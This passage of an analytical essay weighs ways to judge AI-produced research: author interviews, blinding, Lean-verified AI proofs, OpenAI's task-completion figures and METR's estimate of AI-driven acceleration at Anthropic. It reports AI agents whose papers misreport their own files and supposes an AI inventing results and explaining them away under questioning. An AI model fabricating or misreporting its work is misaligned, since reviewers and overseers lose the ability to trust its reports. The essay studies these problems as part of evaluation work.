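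For three of the seven papers, the authors couldn't answer the basic questions. For another three, they could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. Only one paper had an author who answered everything. Two of those who failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and the detector Pangram labelled both as entirely AI-generated.

These numbers are weak evidence about TMLR's submissions as a whole, because Shah chose the papers informally and only from the reject pile, which by then contained more than half of the journal's submissions. They also don't measure how good the papers were. The author who answered every question admitted to a serious error that Shah had found in one of the paper's main conclusions. A paper can also be correct even if the person who submitted it doesn't understand it.

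Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on this, so he and his colleagues have tried to automate the questioning. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eight questions about a paper, such as why it uses a certain method or when that method would fail. They tested 31 researchers, each on one of their own papers and on one they didn't know. The scores distinguished the researchers' own papers from the unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5.

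Multiple-choice questions were almost useless, according to 机器之心, because people could search the PDF for the answers. Open questions worked much better. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper in full beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own paper. But the system's lowest error rate was about 20%, so it might wrongly fail one genuine author in five. Payan and colleagues warn against treating a bad result as proof of misconduct, and point out that someone who understands a paper perfectly can still have fabricated the data.

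To test an AI system this way, a judge would have to question the system that did the research. A system that had invented its results might struggle to explain why one run failed or what the raw data looked like. It might also make up a convincing answer, so the judge would need the logs to check what it said.

### Blinding and access

Blind review protects papers from prejudice against AI, because judges don't know whether an AI wrote them. But hiding the author often means hiding evidence too, because a judge can tell within a few lines of an agent's logs that no human wrote them, and an author can't stay anonymous in an ordinary interview.

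Judges can sometimes see more than the manuscript without learning whether an AI was involved. Si and colleagues showed reviewers the code as well as the paper, and the reviewers still didn't know which ideas were an AI's, because humans had carried out all of them. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,700 before computing costs and reviewers' fees. The design also tests only the AI's ideas, since humans did the rest of the research. METR's maintainers could be kept blind for less money, because a patch is itself the work they had to judge.

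Using judges without a personal stake solves only part of the problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mentions a similar study in the natural sciences, by Ahmed and colleagues, in which the experts who graded the AI's work hadn't written the original papers and so had no answer of their own to defend. But the original papers had already been published, so an agent might have known the results or found them online.

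When an AI has done all the research, judges could score the work after reading the manuscript, again after seeing the code and outputs with any names removed, and a third time after reading the logs. If scores fell after judges saw the code, that would show it contained a problem they couldn't see in the manuscript. A fall after they read the logs would be harder to interpret, because logs reveal both what the author did and that the author was an AI. To separate these effects, an experimenter could tell half of the judges who wrote the paper before they open any files. If those judges give the same manuscript and code lower scores than the other half do, the difference is probably due to prejudice.

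The more likely a paper is to misreport what is in its files, the more reason there is to give up some blinding so that judges can see them. Papers by Kimi Code failed to match their files 77% of the time. For an agent like that, a blind verdict on the text is of very little use, and a judge's dislike of AI is a lesser concern. For an agent like Codex, whose papers failed to match 5% of the time, prejudice could easily distort the result more than hidden fabrication does.

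In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), TMLR's editors announced that they will relax the rules on author anonymity from January 2027, so that authors can submit interactive visualisations and working tools that the public can use. Some authors will also have to pass an automated interview before their work goes to full review.

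## How the tests compare with direct measures of research work

Hiding the author's identity helps when an expert's opinion is the only way to tell whether research is good. Some work can be checked directly. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and an engineer who asks an agent to repair a training run soon finds out whether the run still crashes. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and METR published a lot of evidence from direct checks like these.

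### Mathematics with a declared author

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that a model had written the papers, so readers did not have to guess, and a proof's correctness does not depend on whether readers think a human wrote it.

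OpenAI also published the number of problems it gave the model, a figure that developers of AI scientists often leave out. It was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made at least partial progress on roughly 9% of them. The rate could be very different for another set of problems.

About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can check everything they rely on. Referees accept some bad papers, so acceptance is limited evidence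 that a paper is good. Passing a Lean check is far stronger evidence that a proof is correct, because a false proof has almost no chance of passing.

A person still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, on a technology company's blog, explains that Lean guarantees only the statement written in code. If someone translated the conjecture into code wrongly, the result is a true theorem about something else. Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof, but it takes someone who knows the field.

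The other papers depended on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised 14 others that day and made more corrections later in October (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722 released, but the share with serious errors could be higher, because people had hardly begun to read the papers.

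One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to many hard optimisation problems, and the proof has a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for years, first compared the paper to the writing of someone on psychedelics. On his blog, Aaronson quotes her at greater length, including her description of it as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She found many of the citations irrelevant and had to ask another OpenAI model to piece together claims scattered through the text. A referee with only the manuscript might well have rejected it, even though the proof is correct and the conjecture is central to the field.

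*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months, so nobody would mistake it for an ordinary human proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. In 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Those proofs would also have passed a Lean check. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* quotes the keeper of the problem list as saying that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Lean also doesn't check scholarly conduct. In August 2026, OpenAI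 vouched for the correctness of some earlier results while mathematicians accused it of breaking academic norms, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

### How OpenAI counts finished tasks

OpenAI also measures how often agents finish the work that its own researchers give them. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only about 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished models to users, which Udinmwen (2026) calls core software engineering in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

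A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded. The agent classified only tasks whose real outcome it could find out, and OpenAI left out cases where the agent remained uncertain. If the November figures used the same method, they also depend on an AI judge, though one that looks for what happened rather than giving an opinion of a paper.

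This classifier can also make mistakes. If it mislabeled one success in ten and one failure in ten, the reported success rates of 23% and 46% would correspond to true rates of about 16% and 45%, so agents would have improved more than the reported figures suggest. Leaving out uncertain cases could distort the results more. If the classifier couldn't classify 30% of tasks, a reported rate of 46% could mean a success rate anywhere from 32% to 62% across all tasks.

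The researchers also gave agents different work in October than in March. If agents did only the two jobs above, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of their tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement at either job. The Rundown AI points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the actual increase. A discrimination test on a fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but the tasks would soon be out of date.

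Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. By this measure, Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though some of the ratings came from Claude itself. OpenAI's 46% measures something different, so comparing the two figures can't establish which company's agents are better.

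### How METR measured acceleration

A lab's agents could finish many tasks without making its research much faster, for example if researchers were mostly waiting for computing time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about 15 employees and studying unpublished data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

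Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the main calculation, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

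METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in progress. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

This guess is much less certain than the benchmark scores, because there was no similar lab working without AI to compare with. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on its index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause this time. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

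According to Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Asking employees how much AI helps them is even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Even accurate answers would be hard to convert into an estimate of research progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the roughly fourfold gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough.

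### Told apart or not, good or poor

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that producing work indistinguishable from a human's is enough to show competence, but not required for it. On this premise, good AI work can be easy to recognise, but there can be no poor AI work that every judge fails to recognise. The table gives an example of each combination with real judges.

| | Good work | Poor work |
|---|---|---|
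| **Told apart from human work** | The Unique Games proof, which Lean accepted and an expert found bizarre | 34 of ChatGPT's 50 medical abstracts in Gao's study, which all described studies that never took place |
| **Not told apart** | ChatGPT's function for rotating a point, typical of code that 44 developers couldn't tell from human code | The other 16 abstracts |

The two cells for poor work come from the same batch of abstracts, so the 16 that passed were no better as research than the 34 that failed. The premise could still hold for an ideal judge, but forecasters have only real judges, who can miss even obvious signs. According to Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*, the news site 404 Media found 115 articles on Google Scholar that contained a chatbot's stock phrase about its "last knowledge update".

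Moshkovitz knew that an AI had written the Unique Games proof, so her reaction wasn't an authorship test. She would presumably have noticed something odd even if she hadn't known.

The example of good work that passed is only a few lines of code. Nobody seems to have put a substantial AI discovery through an authorship test and also checked that it was right. METR's study came close, since maintainers accepted some AI patches without knowing who wrote them, but it didn't ask them to guess the author. Journals have also published proofs that a system called AxiomProver wrote and Lean checked. But Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that human mathematicians write the explanations that go with the proofs, so a referee sees human prose.

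So AI's most impressive results are in the top left cell, where they would count as failures on an authorship test. A forecaster who relied on such tests would have had little warning of the autumn's mathematical results.

### What direct measures miss

The model that wrote the 722 manuscripts didn't choose its 4,000 problems. Mathematicians had already decided that the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were worth proving, so nobody had to judge whether the answers mattered. In the studies of abstracts, humans had also done the research. This model did the hard part of the research itself, but its success doesn't show that it could have come up with a good conjecture.

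In other sciences, too, people still mostly choose the research question. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for broad directions, but they usually supplied the specific question themselves and asked for help refining it. They may do this out of habit as much as from a low opinion of the AI's ideas. At OpenAI, high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote as of August. Researchers there complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They also said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so the division of labour may be changing quickly.

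Success rates also leave out most work that has no checkable answer. OpenAI's classifier had to find a real outcome, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but warns that it may not apply to messier work. Neither measure would record the valuable work of a researcher who spends a month deciding to abandon a project.

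Direct measures can also reach a ceiling. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. An expert comparing two pieces of work can still judge which is better, even if both would get full marks on a benchmark.

Blind quality ratings are most useful for these gaps. Experts could compare research questions from AI systems and from scientists, without knowing the source of each, and say which ones they would spend a year on. Si and colleagues' experiment showed that experts are bad at predicting which ideas will work, so someone would have to carry out at least some of the projects before drawing conclusions about how well AI systems choose research questions.

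In mathematics, an experimenter could show mathematicians pairs of proofs that Lean had already accepted, one by a human and one by an AI, and ask which taught them more. Since both proofs would be correct, any preference would be about clarity or insight.

Later research can also show whether a result was important, without a panel of experts. OpenAI's October release included a faster method of multiplying large tables of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes how the company proved in late November that no method has a lower exponent. The exponent measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the table. The proof showed that the October paper's main result was the best possible, even if experts might disagree about the paper's style.

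### Which evidence to use for which forecast

For a question such as whether AI will prove a given conjecture by 2028, checked proofs should count for far more than any expert's opinion of a manuscript. Task success rates and METR's estimate are the best evidence for how soon AI will take over ordinary work in AI labs. A forecaster should lower the success rates somewhat if the question includes work without a clear outcome. Direct evidence left some uncertainty even inside Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

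An acceptance test directly measures whether an AI-written paper will get into a leading conference. An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be of limited help in answering that question. Authorship tests deserve the most weight for questions about deception, such as whether referees will notice fabricated papers.

In judging whether AI can run a research programme, blind ratings of completed projects and shadow evaluations deserve more weight than task counts, because they include the choice of what to do next. But these methods are slow and expensive, so there are few such studies, and the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear.

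The two kinds of evidence will sometimes conflict. If Lean accepts a proof that experts find unreadable, a forecaster should use Lean's result to judge whether the proof is correct and the experts' opinion to judge how much work it will take to understand.
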